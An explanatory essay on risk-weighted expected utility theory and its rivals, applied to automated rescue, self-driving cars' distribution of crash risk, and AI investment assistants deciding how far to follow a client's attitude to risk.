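Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He includes the agent's attitude to risk in the utilities of the outcomes, so the same sum of money can have different utilities depending on the gamble it came from.

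For the Allais lotteries, this works like the appeal to regret, and it can require a very large difference in utility between getting nothing after choosing B and getting nothing after choosing D. If the two prizes have utilities of 1 and 2, A has an expected utility of 1 and B's prizes contribute 1.09 to B's expected utility. A is therefore better only if getting nothing after choosing B has a utility below −9, while getting nothing after choosing D can still have a utility of 0.

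Bob, however, dislikes the gamble itself, and does not expect winning nothing to feel worse because he gambled. Clatterbuck and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish a dislike of risk from the value someone places on outcomes. Kate thinks a fashionable restaurant is much better than a mediocre one, but chooses the mediocre one because the other might have no table. Tate also chooses the mediocre one, but because he dislikes the food at the fashionable one. If we record only a single utility for each option, we cannot tell Kate from Tate, even though only Kate would switch if a table at the fashionable restaurant became certain.

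Pettigrew's result weakens one argument for REU, because if his redescriptions are legitimate, expected utility theory can count the Allais preferences as rational. But the more freely a theorist can redescribe outcomes, the fewer preferences the theory rules out, as Machina's paradox showed. A defender of expected utility theory who accepts every preference that Buchak accepts no longer disagrees with her about what people may rationally choose.

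### The same caution at every stake

In Buchak's theory a person has one r for all her decisions, and Armendt asks why she should. He compares a gamble between gaining and losing 10 units of utility with a gamble between gaining and losing a billion, where the loss is something like a slow death by torture. REU requires the same r for both. He likens this to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they do it the same way every time.

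The philosophers Bottomley and Williamson propose a rival without this feature in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024). In their weighted-linear utility theory, the extra weight depends on how good an outcome is and not on its rank. Each outcome x gets a weight w(x), which is larger for worse outcomes, and the value of an option is

WLU(A) = [w(x₁)p₁u(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)pₙu(xₙ)] / [w(x₁)p₁ + … + w(xₙ)pₙ]

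If all the weights are equal, this reduces to expected utility. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Bottomley and Williamson's main example of a weight function for money is w(x) = 1/(1 + ⁴√x). The table applies it to several 50–50 gambles, assuming that each additional dollar adds the same utility.

| Even chance of | Average | Worth under REU, r(p) = p² | Worth under weighted-linear utility |
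|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $1 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.33 |
| $0 or $100 | $50 | $25 | $19 |
| $0 or $1 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | about $30,000 |
| $10,000 or $10,100 | $10,050 | $10,025 | $10,050 |

The weighted-linear agent becomes more cautious as the stakes rise and is almost risk-neutral when the two outcomes are about equally good. With the same weights, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the prizes, she also has the Allais preferences.

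Bottomley and Williamson also object that REU violates betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent between either one and a coin flip between them. An REU agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility is indifferent between a certain $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. A coin flip between these two options gives her a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $100. Its REU is 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, so she would pay up to $6.25 to avoid a coin flip between two options she likes equally. Weighted-linear utility avoids this because it is a kind of average, and mixing two options with the same average leaves it unchanged.

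Buchak could reply that the coin toss creates a new gamble, and that an agent may care about the overall spread of its outcomes. This reply is consistent with her view, but it is harder to accept here than in the Allais case, because the agent would be equally content with either result of the toss.

### The cost of dropping the sure-thing principle

REU keeps a weak form of dominance. If one option is at least as good as another whichever ticket comes up, and better on some tickets, the agent must prefer it. This principle does not rank A and B, because A is better on ticket 1 and B on tickets 2 to 11.

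The philosopher Arif Ahmed, reviewing Buchak's book, thinks the best reasons for this principle support a stronger one, which applies to groups of tickets. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y and can choose between two coin tosses. Both give the same fixed prize on tails, but on heads the first gives X and the second gives Y. It seems obvious that you should choose the first, but Buchak's principles allow you to choose the second. She answers that the fixed prize can change how risky the whole option is. Ahmed's example makes allowing the second choice look hard to accept, although anyone who agrees with Allais that chances complement each other has already accepted it.

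Another consequence is that an agent cannot value bets one at a time. Joyce imagines Jacob, who values every cent equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². A bookmaker offers him a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. The bet costs 10 cents but is worth only 9 cents to him (0.3² × $1), so he refuses. A second bookmaker offers him 50 cents to take the other side and pay out $1 if the event occurs. He would want at least 51 cents, so he refuses again. If he had accepted both offers, the $1 payouts would have cancelled out, leaving him 40 cents ahead whether or not the event occurred.

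Buchak replies that Jacob should look ahead. If he knows that the second offer is coming, he can see that taking both is his best plan, so he takes the first. If he doesn't know, he misses the 40 cents through ignorance, not irrationality. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but an expected utility maximiser with the same values would accept each bet on its own merits and collect the money without foresight. Briggs counts this dependence on context as a disadvantage of REU, and suggests that one might keep the theory as a supplement to expected utility theory instead of a replacement.

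### Paying not to know

Looking ahead does not remove every difficulty. Suppose Bob has r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and will soon choose between A and B. Before he chooses, he will learn for free whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11, unless he pays $1 to choose without this information.

1. Without the information, he prefers A, which scores 1, to B, which scores 0.9901.
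2. If he learns that the ticket is among 1 to 11, A still gives him a certain million and scores 1. B now gives him a 10/11 chance of $5 million and scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. He will choose B.
3. If he learns that the ticket is among 12 to 100, both options pay $1 million and his choice makes no difference.
4. Accepting the information therefore gives him the same chances as choosing B at the start. He thinks that B is worse than A, so he pays the $1, chooses A and ends up with $999,999.

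If Bob values each dollar of the first million equally, he would pay up to $9,900 to avoid the information. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A would accept the information, choose A anyway and end up with the full million, so she is certain to do better than Bob.

Bob pays because he is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts his later choices and takes them into account. A naive chooser does not look ahead and so abandons his plan. If B pays $1 extra on tickets 12 to 100, a naive Bob first takes A, but whatever he then learns, he prefers B and will pay 50 cents to switch. He could have had B at the start for nothing. A resolute chooser, who makes a plan and keeps to it, avoids both losses. He takes the information and chooses A, even if he learns that the ticket is among 1 to 11 and B looks better.

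Any theory that permits the Allais preferences has some version of this problem, because the two pairs of lotteries become the same choice once the agent learns that the ticket is among 1 to 11. If she would then take the gamble, the information reverses her preference for A over B. If she would take the certain million, as Savage would, it reverses her preference for D over C. A weighted-linear agent with the weights above would take the million, so she would pay to avoid the information before choosing between C and D.

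Buchak argues that a sophisticated Bob does nothing irrational. He cannot learn the information and then take A, as an expected utility maximiser would, because he can't control what he will choose later. The information could also mislead him. If ticket 1 is going to win, learning that the winner is among tickets 1 to 11 will raise his confidence that it is among tickets 2 to 11 from 10% to 91%, and lead him to give up a million for nothing.

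Ahmed argues that Bob does have the option. Only Bob's own preference for B will prevent him from taking A later, and foreseeing that he won't want an option doesn't make it unavailable. Ahmed compares Bob to a man who prefers one glass of wine to none and none to two, but who knows that after one glass he will want a second. The man drinks nothing and misses the single glass he wanted most. Ahmed also finds it irrational for Bob to want to avoid information that he knows he will afterwards be glad to have, or at least not mind having, whatever it turns out to be.

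Buchak has more trouble with this last objection, because it does not depend on what counts as an available option. Her best answer may be to recommend resolute choice, which she regards as a permissible way to use her theory. Bob would then keep his dollar, but he would sometimes have to act against his preference at the time.

### Would a machine avoid such losses?

Some researchers use losses like Bob's to argue that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. They argue that if an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, others can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose, and that developers and competition will remove such weaknesses from highly capable systems. If they are right, AI systems would have the Allais preferences only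 temporarily, if at all.

The claim about the axioms is not quite true, because although there are exploitation arguments for transitivity and independence, none shows that violating continuity leads to a certain loss. Continuity is the axiom that a small enough chance of a bad outcome is worth taking to get a better one. Bob violates independence, so this exception doesn't help him.

The claim that capable systems will avoid exploitation is more doubtful. To exploit Bob, someone has to know his preferences, control what he learns and when, and be able to offer the prizes. Most people who take advantage of others use fraud, force or better information, which can work even against an agent that satisfies every axiom. Organisations can also succeed despite having exploitable preferences. Companies continue to use majority voting on their boards, even though a board of three directors can then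 favour plan X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

Removing the weakness also takes effort that developers could instead spend on making a system better at detecting fraud. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for a system with a detailed picture of the world, so real systems can only approximate it. A system that designs its own successor may also leave the violation uncorrected. If it prefers A and D, a successor that obeys independence will choose against those preferences in at least one of the two pairs.

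Even if the prediction were true, we would learn little from it alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can choose the function freely. Bob's payment, for example, maximises expected utility if he attaches enough value to not knowing. To predict what a machine will do, we also need to know what it assigns utility to.

The argument supports only a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes systems towards expected utility where others can exploit them. The pressure would be strong on a trading program that deals all day with rivals who can study its choices, and weak on a program that helps a patient choose an operation once. Ahmed notes that many theorists doubt whether resolute choice is generally feasible, but even if people can't reliably keep to their plans, a designer might be able to build a machine that does. Such a machine would not pay Bob's dollar,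 but it would keep the certain million after learning that the ticket was among 1 to 11, even though the gamble was now worth more by its own formula.

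## The rescue centre and the self-driving car

Designers of artificial agents usually aim to maximise expected utility, whether or not anyone would exploit an agent that didn't. As Thoma describes the standard method, they write an objective function, which scores each possible result by how far it meets the agent's goals. They then program or train the agent to maximise its expected score. For a simple nutritional assistant, the score might be the number of calories a person eats. For a self-driving car, it would combine a fast journey, low fuel use and few accidents, with weights for trading one against another. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent in their AI textbook as one that should "select an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure".

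Patents from Google and Waymo use the same criterion, according to Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

An agent that works this way is risk-neutral about its objective, so it must value a guaranteed 10 points the same as an even chance of 20 or none. Thoma complains that designers seldom acknowledge this commitment to risk neutrality, although decision theorists dispute it.

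### Two cautious choices

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre has one team and must choose which of two fatal accidents to send it to. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, and nothing else distinguishes the accidents. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre takes it.

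Thoma expects that many human coordinators, given time to think, would save the one person for certain, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A coordinator could defend the choice by saying that she did not want to risk saving nobody. Because the coordinator values every life equally, her caution is pure risk aversion, like that of the charity collector who took the sure £100. For readers who still prefer the gamble, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble then saves 1.02 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre must still choose it over the certain rescue, even though it will probably save nobody.

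In her other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it hits and kills them. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming up from behind crashes into it and both people in that car die. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Staying means 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes means 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out killing two people.

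This case is less convincing. Staying makes it three times as likely that somebody dies, and a fairly cautious person might still want to change lanes. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², which favours the certain rescue, favours changing lanes here too. People may also want the car to stay for a reason other than caution. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a study whose participants wanted an automated car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this gave the best result. Swapping the two risks would help separate the explanations. Someone who still wants the car to stay when staying might kill two people is probably following a default.

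### The same choices many times over

Few human coordinators would face such a choice twice, but a designer decides in advance how every copy of a system will choose. Thoma therefore imagines the rescue choice repeated 100 times and the lane choice repeated 100,000 times, assuming that the results are independent and that the system makes the same choice each time.

A policy of certain rescues saves exactly 100 people. The gambling policy saves 150 on average, and fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed. The chance of this is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300, well below the 0.5% limit that Thoma gives. The table also includes her 34% version and the lane choice.

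| Choice | Repetitions | Cautious policy, average | Risk-neutral policy, average | Chance that the cautious policy does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for certain, or a 50% chance of three | 100 | 100 saved | 150 saved | 0.04% |
| One for certain, or a 34% chance of three | 100 | 100 saved | 102 saved | 46% |
| One for certain, or a 34% chance of three | 27,000 | 27,000 saved | 27,540 saved | 1% |
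| Stay in lane, or change lanes | 100,000 | 300 killed | 200 killed | 0.01% |

In the first row, the coordinator's reason for caution no longer applies. She wanted to avoid saving nobody, and that outcome is practically impossible over 100 attempts. Even when the gambling policy does worse, it saves only three or four fewer people on average. A designer who insisted on guaranteed rescues would give up about 50 lives to avoid a tiny chance of losing a few.

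Repetition alone does not make the gamble nearly certain to save more people. In the 34% version, where the gamble is only slightly better on average, it takes about 27,000 rescues to bring the chance that caution does better down to 1%. The designer of a system that will make a few dozen such choices can't claim that near-certainty. But as Thoma notes, an individual who faces the same kind of choice very often may have reason to be risk-neutral herself.

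### Samuelson's bet

Compared with the certain rescue, the 50% gamble gains two lives or loses one, which gives it the same structure as a famous bet. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson described offering some colleagues at lunch a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. The odds and the ratio of gain to loss match those of the rescue choice, so the chance of losing money overall on 100 bets is also 1 in 2,300.

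Samuelson proved that the colleague could not give both answers if he was maximising expected utility and would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth the series might bring him to. After 99 bets, he would refuse the 100th, whatever the earlier results. That would effectively make the 99th bet the last, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

Samuelson also attacked the idea that being almost sure to win is a good enough reason to bet. A rule of choosing whatever will probably leave one better off would recommend a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also lead someone to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. His criticism gives reason for caution about Thoma's claim that the near certainty of a better total is decisive. Her conclusion holds in the 50% rescue case because the rare bad results are only slightly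 worse than 100 certain rescues, but a designer has to check the size of the possible loss as well as its probability.

Some economists have concluded from Samuelson's proof that it is irrational to refuse the single bet. Others, including Rabin, think that both of the colleague's answers are sensible and that expected utility theory must be wrong. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson identifies the premise they disagree about: if you would not want another bet after any possible result of the first 99, you should not want it before you know the result. This resembles the principle that Ahmed defended against Buchak, and people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to doubt it. Another bet adds $50 to the average whether or not the first 99 are over. Once they are over, it exposes the colleague to a standard deviation of $150, but while they are still open, it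 increases the standard deviation of the whole package by only about $7.50. REU with r(p) = p² allows both of the colleague's answers.

Thoma doesn't need to settle this dispute, because in her cases different people face the single choice and the repeated one, and they can choose differently without contradicting each other. In Stefánsson's example, someone who buys one laptop might pay for a warranty, while a firm that buys 100 would probably do without, since the money it saved would almost certainly cover the repairs.

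### Acting for a user or for a regulator

Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. If a car acts for its owner, its designer should consider the single dangerous situation a driver might face, and allow for a cautious choice. If it acts for the manufacturer or a regulator, the designer should consider all such situations together, and risk neutrality looks right. Owners and regulators cannot avoid the problem by negotiating, because they would first have to agree on which decision they were discussing.

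Sometimes owners have their own reasons to want a common rule. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller point out that if owners could choose their cars' ethics settings, each might choose a selfish one even though all would prefer every car to have an altruistic one. In Thoma's cases, however, what other cars do does not affect the risks that any one car faces, so a cautious owner gets nothing in return for accepting a risk-neutral rule.

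One argument for acting on the owner's behalf is liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and companies should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. Cars could have a risk setting, like the personal ethics setting some writers have proposed. If the designer can't find out the owner's attitude to risk, one proposal is to err on the side of caution. Another argument is that if the law holds owners responsible for what their cars do, it seems unfair to program the cars in a way that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Owners may also see the crash and have to live with the memory.

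A reader of a blog post by Thoma objected that if either choice is permissible for an individual, the designer cannot get a definite answer from human judgement. A risk setting would partly meet this objection by letting the owner choose. But if every owner chose to stay in lane, the 100,000 lane choices would kill 100 more people on average.

Liberal neutrality is also hard to apply to either case. A patient who chooses a safer treatment is deciding about her own life, but the self-driving car's passenger is safe whichever lane the car takes, and three strangers bear the risk. Thoma observes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was properly hers to make. It is doubtful that owning a car gives someone the right to use her own attitude to risk to decide which strangers are in danger.

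The strangers' attitudes to risk do not support the cautious policy either. Suppose four people know that one of them will be in the first accident and three in the second, but not who will be where. The certain rescue gives each of them a 25% chance of survival, and the 50% gamble gives each a 37.5% chance. Since each will either live or die, even a very cautious person should want the higher chance. This argument works even for a single rescue. Once they know where they are, the person in the first accident will want the certain rescue. Before that, the coordinator can't claim to be cautious on their behalf, because her caution is about the total number saved.

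Thoma points out one reason for cars to act for the regulator or designer, which is that designers determine thousands of choices at once. To build cautious cars, they would have to ignore extra deaths that they can foresee. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin add that it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky owners responsible, because whether a car ever meets a stumbling pedestrian is largely a matter of chance. They would hold all owners responsible as a group. Thoma notes that holding the company responsible would also avoid the unfairness.

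The drawback of this answer is that machines would make choices that thoughtful people in the same position would reject. Companies and governments would also gain control over decisions that drivers and rescue coordinators used to make themselves. Splitting responsibility between designers and owners would not solve the problem, because designers could object to being blamed for the extra deaths a cautious fleet causes, and owners could object to answering for gambles they would never have taken.

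### When a whole fleet fails together

The figures for repeated choices assume that the results are independent. But cars that run the same software can make the same mistake, and one storm can stop many rescue teams. If one factor decided all 100 rescue gambles, there would be an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody. The designer would then face the coordinator's original choice with every number multiplied by 100.

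Even a weak connection makes a large difference. If one gamble has a standard deviation of σ and any two of n gambles have a correlation of ρ, the average result per gamble has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For the 50% rescue gamble, σ is 1.5 lives. Over 100 independent gambles, the average has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the gamble's advantage of half a life is more than three standard deviations. If the gambles have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the advantage is about one standard deviation. The chance that certain rescues do better then rises from 0.04% to roughly 16%. More repetitions barely reduce this chance, because the first ρ in the formula doesn't shrink as n grows.

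Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the cars' software has a hidden fault that makes them all misjudge traffic from behind. With the fault, changing lanes causes a fatal crash 1.05% of the time, and without it 0.05% of the time, so the overall chance is still 0.1%. Over 100,000 choices, changing lanes kills about 2,100 people if the fault exists and 100 if it doesn't, compared with about 300 for staying. Changing lanes still causes 200 deaths on average, but the cautious policy of staying now has a 5% chance of doing better, in which case it saves about 1,800 lives.

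A regulator who chose to stay in lane would accept 100 more deaths on average to avoid a 5% chance of a disaster. This is no longer obviously unreasonable, because she now faces one large gamble instead of many small ones, and Thoma's defence of caution in single choices can apply to her too. But this doesn't show that she should be cautious, because changing lanes still has fewer expected deaths and still gives a better chance of survival to a stranger who doesn't know which position she will be in. Shared faults can also count against the cautious option, for example if the software fails to notice people at the roadside. Even so, a regulator can consistently be almost risk-neutral about independent accidents and cautious about faults that could affect every car.

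Shared faults are a realistic concern. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that errors in perceiving and classifying objects remain the main failures in deployed automated vehicles. Cars from one manufacturer are likely to share the software that makes these errors. The review also warns that communication between vehicles gives attackers many more ways in. Automated cars have driven far fewer miles than the billions needed to support strong claims about fatal crashes. A figure like 0.1% is therefore only an estimate, and any error in it applies to every car that relies on it.

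### How people want cars to distribute risk

Thoma's claims about what people would choose are her own judgements, but Krügel and Uhl have collected some related evidence. In their 2024 study, 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and moved the car left or right to where they thought it should drive. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and the instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved.

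People moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two of the slider's 99 steps for each additional passenger. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this raised their own risk. Almost everyone in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest for the self-driving car's passenger, so confusion does not explain the result. But the risk was imaginary, and people might be less generous in a real car.

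Other experiments had similar results. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), participants in three online studies also wanted to balance the probability of an accident against its severity. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) found similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports that most participants would program their car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, although the perceived risk of injury affected their answers.

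These results show that people want cars to do more than avoid as many collisions as possible. But a car that minimised expected deaths would also keep further away from the fuller vehicle, so the results don't show that people want cars to be risk-averse about the number of deaths. To test for such risk aversion, researchers would need choices like Thoma's, where the option with fewer expected deaths could also kill more people at once.

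Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample. They argue that it is acceptable to impose a risk on people who have agreed to it, and that people surveyed in advance can state principles they might abandon in the heat of the moment. This is a better argument than inferring what is right from what is popular, but people who disagree with the average answer have not consented to it. The survey also showed each person a single traffic scene, so it did not resolve the moral proxy problem. Someone might position the car differently if she knew that a million cars would do the same.

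### Planning software that distributes risk

Since 2023, engineers have built planners that calculate the risk to each road user. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023) combines five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, reports that this algorithm put cyclists at less risk in simulations than a selfish algorithm did. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the same model.

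Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. The car may have enough information to establish that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver can't predict what it will do. The researchers' planner can minimise risk as estimated from the automated car's point of view, from other road users' points of view, or as an average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, the average worked best overall. Compared with using only the car's point of view, it raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers had to choose how uncertain each one was about the car's movements, so the figures may not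 carry over to real traffic.

These planners mainly address fairness, a problem that Thoma deliberately sets aside. If harming either of two people would be equally bad, expected utility theory gives the same value to harming a particular one and to tossing a coin to decide which. A rule that gives priority to the worst off can distinguish these options. But caring about who bears a risk is different from being cautious about the total harm. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision, so a 1% chance of a severe crash counts the same as a 10% chance of one a tenth as severe. Their planner takes other road users into account but is still risk-neutral about severity. The maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner departs from minimising expected harm, because it can rule out the action with the lowest total risk if that action puts one person in too much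 danger.

Regulators also consider more than the total number of deaths. UN and EU rules require the absence of "unreasonable risk", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). This standard does not by itself require risk neutrality. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle should be safer overall than a human driver in comparable conditions and should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. By their standard, a fleet that halved road deaths could still be unacceptable if it killed more pedestrians.

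## AI assistants and automated investment advice

If any machine should follow its user's attitude to risk, it is an assistant that invests her savings, because it mostly puts her own money at risk. A self-driving car puts strangers at risk, which weakens its owner's claim to decide how cautious it should be. Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, already use online questionnaires to ask a client about her finances, plans and willingness to take risks, then recommend a mix of shares, bonds and cash or buy one for her. But a cautious person may not want her savings invested cautiously, and the service has to find out her attitude to risk before it can follow it.

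### Three views of choosing for another person

Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), describes a patient who values every year of her life equally and has two possible treatments. One will shorten her life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it. The second treatment shortens her life by 1.8 years on average, so it is the risk-neutral choice, but Thoma thinks the patient could also reasonably choose the first to rule out losing 18 years. Now suppose someone else has to decide for her and knows all of this, including her attitude to risk.

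On what Thoma calls the permissive view, a person choosing for a patient may act on any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the required view, they must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, regardless of what either person prefers. On the deferential view, they must adopt the patient's attitude.

Supporters of deference mainly argue that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest, so a decision-maker who ignores it does not serve her interests, and that deferring respects her autonomy. The philosopher Luc Bovens rejects deference because people who choose for others feel responsible for what happens. He thinks decision-makers may reasonably be more cautious than the person they are choosing for, since they would have to answer for a disaster. Thoma replies that if decision-makers may choose the attitude to risk, it is hard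 to see why they may only be more cautious than that person and never bolder.

The way people actually choose for others fits the permissive view best. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's choices for others have little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. This evidence supports the permissive view only if people usually meet their obligations when they choose for others, and anyone who doubted that Allais's engineers were reliable about lotteries can doubt that too.

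The case for deference may also depend on whose decision it would normally be. Thoma thinks it is stronger for a relative who decides for an unconscious patient than for a minister who funds hospitals. The relative makes a choice that the patient would otherwise have made herself, and may have instructions from her, while no patient could have made the minister's choice alone. An investment service is in much the same position as the relative, because the client could have invested the money herself and has told the service what she wants.

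### Caution as a default

Buchak's rule for choosing for others is to adopt the person's own attitude to risk if one knows it, and otherwise to use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance whose attitude is unknown has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. Buchak thinks either would be a sensible choice for oneself, but that one should give the acquaintance ice.

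She contrasts this with buying him ice cream without knowing which flavour he likes, where it makes sense to go by what most people prefer. But learning that most people would risk the heat does not entitle anyone to risk it for him. If she is right, a robo-adviser should not base its advice to a new client on the average client's attitude to risk.

Her reason for the asymmetry is that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up worse off. If the heat leaves the man in agony, telling him that he might have felt much better is a poor answer, but if the ice leaves him with his original ache, we can give the good answer that heat might have made it far worse. Buchak (2026) links this problem to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens across people. One version treats a person's possible futures like separate people and gives priority to the worst off. Thoma points out that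 if the worst-off possible self deserves priority, it should still deserve it when we know that the person is bold, and then deferring to the person would be wrong.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule counts the harm of a bad result but not the harm of missing a good one. This matters more for savings than for a sore shoulder. They reproduce figures from the brokerage Charles Schwab for three model portfolios, which show how $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown over the following decades:

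| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Final value | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Annual return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Standard deviation of annual return | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

A service that gave a client the conservative portfolio because it did not know her attitude to risk would have cost her about $287,000 compared with the moderate one. It would also have spared her a loss of almost a third of her savings along the way. She might be grateful for that but could still reasonably complain about the $287,000, so a client can fault a decision-maker for being too cautious. Buchak's rule is more convincing as a temporary measure, for the short time before the service asks the client what she wants.

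In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht (2021) argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a gamble for someone else even when a safer option has a better average result. She thinks this is easiest to justify when the person has only bad options. If the safe option would certainly leave someone below a decent standard of living, the gamble may be their only chance of reaching it.

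A robo-adviser can ask its clients about their attitudes to risk, but nobody can ask future generations. Some philosophers have used a rule like Buchak's to argue for caution on their behalf, and even to argue that preventing human extinction is less important as a result, because human survival also carries serious risks. Mogensen objects to extending the rule to future generations in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

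### A proxy or a tool

In their 2024 report, Clatterbuck and colleagues apply Thoma's three views to AI agents and describe two kinds of assistant. A proxy, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name, represents the user, so it should copy her attitude to risk. A tool is meant to produce good results, so its developers set its attitude to risk or offer a few versions to choose from, much as a workplace pension scheme offers a few funds. Clatterbuck and colleagues' proxy always acts for the user, whereas Thoma's moral proxy could also act for a designer or a regulator.

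There are many possibilities in between. Developers could copy the user's risk attitude within certain limits, or start from a default that she can partly adjust. They could also fix a different attitude for each kind of task, making an assistant more cautious with savings than with restaurant bookings.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, produced the report, and OpenAI funded it through a grant for research on AI agents. OpenAI sells AI assistants, so it has an interest in who is blamed when they do harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues openly include developers' legal and reputational risks among the reasons for limiting what users can choose. These risks give a company reason to set limits but don't establish what it owes its users, so the report's moral arguments need to hold without them.

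According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on whether people value their attitude to risk for itself or only as a means to results. In their example, you are fairly cautious, but your financial adviser stakes your retirement savings on an extremely risky bet. The bet pays off, and you end up with slightly more than a safer investment would have given you. The adviser has deprived you of something you value only if you also cared about not having your savings put at risk. This suggests that you need a proxy if you did care about that, and that a tool is good enough if your caution was only a way of getting money.

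This example makes the first answer look worse than it is, because an extremely risky bet with someone's pension is reckless on any view of risk attitudes. It is fairer to compare two sensible investments. Suppose a client asks for the conservative portfolio, the service buys the moderate one, and she retires with more money. If she cared only about the result, the service found another reasonable way to give her what she wanted. If she also cared about the risk itself, the service exposed her for decades to risk she had asked to avoid.

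Whether risk attitudes are part of a person's ends or a way of pursuing them does not by itself settle whether an AI assistant should defer to them. Buchak thinks they are a way of pursuing one's ends, and she still supports deference. Thoma gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for her need not respect this habit, because it is an arbitrary way of choosing between equally good means. If caution is like that, there is little reason to defer to it. But caution may be an important part of someone's character, or a considered decision about how to weigh good and bad possibilities.

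Thoma also notes that a cautious person might prefer that someone acting for her take more risks than she would. A questionnaire covering only a client's feelings about risk would miss this preference. The service should also ask how much risk she wants it to take with her money, and it should respect her answer even if her caution is only a means to an end.

### One year or twenty

The same attitude to risk can lead a client to choose different investments depending on the period she has in mind. Suppose she values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². She can keep $10,000 in cash, which earns nothing, or put it in a fund that each year is equally likely to rise by 20% or fall by 10%.

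Over one year, the fund will leave her with $12,000 or $9,000. She values that at $9,000 + 0.25 × $3,000 = $9,750, so she prefers the cash. Over 20 years, if each year's return is independent of the others, she values the fund at about $17,300, so she prefers the fund. There is a 13% chance that she will finish with less than $10,000, but the median result is about $21,600. An assistant that copied her one-year choice every January would keep her in cash for 20 years, although by her own standard the fund is much better over that time.

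Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the same problem without the figures. A client who makes the safe choice for every investment is likely to end up with much less in retirement, which may be the outcome she fears most. They note that financial advisers usually offer packages that experts manage, rather than giving clients full control of individual investments. An assistant that learns from a client's approval of each decision could make the problem worse, because she would reward it for every safe choice.

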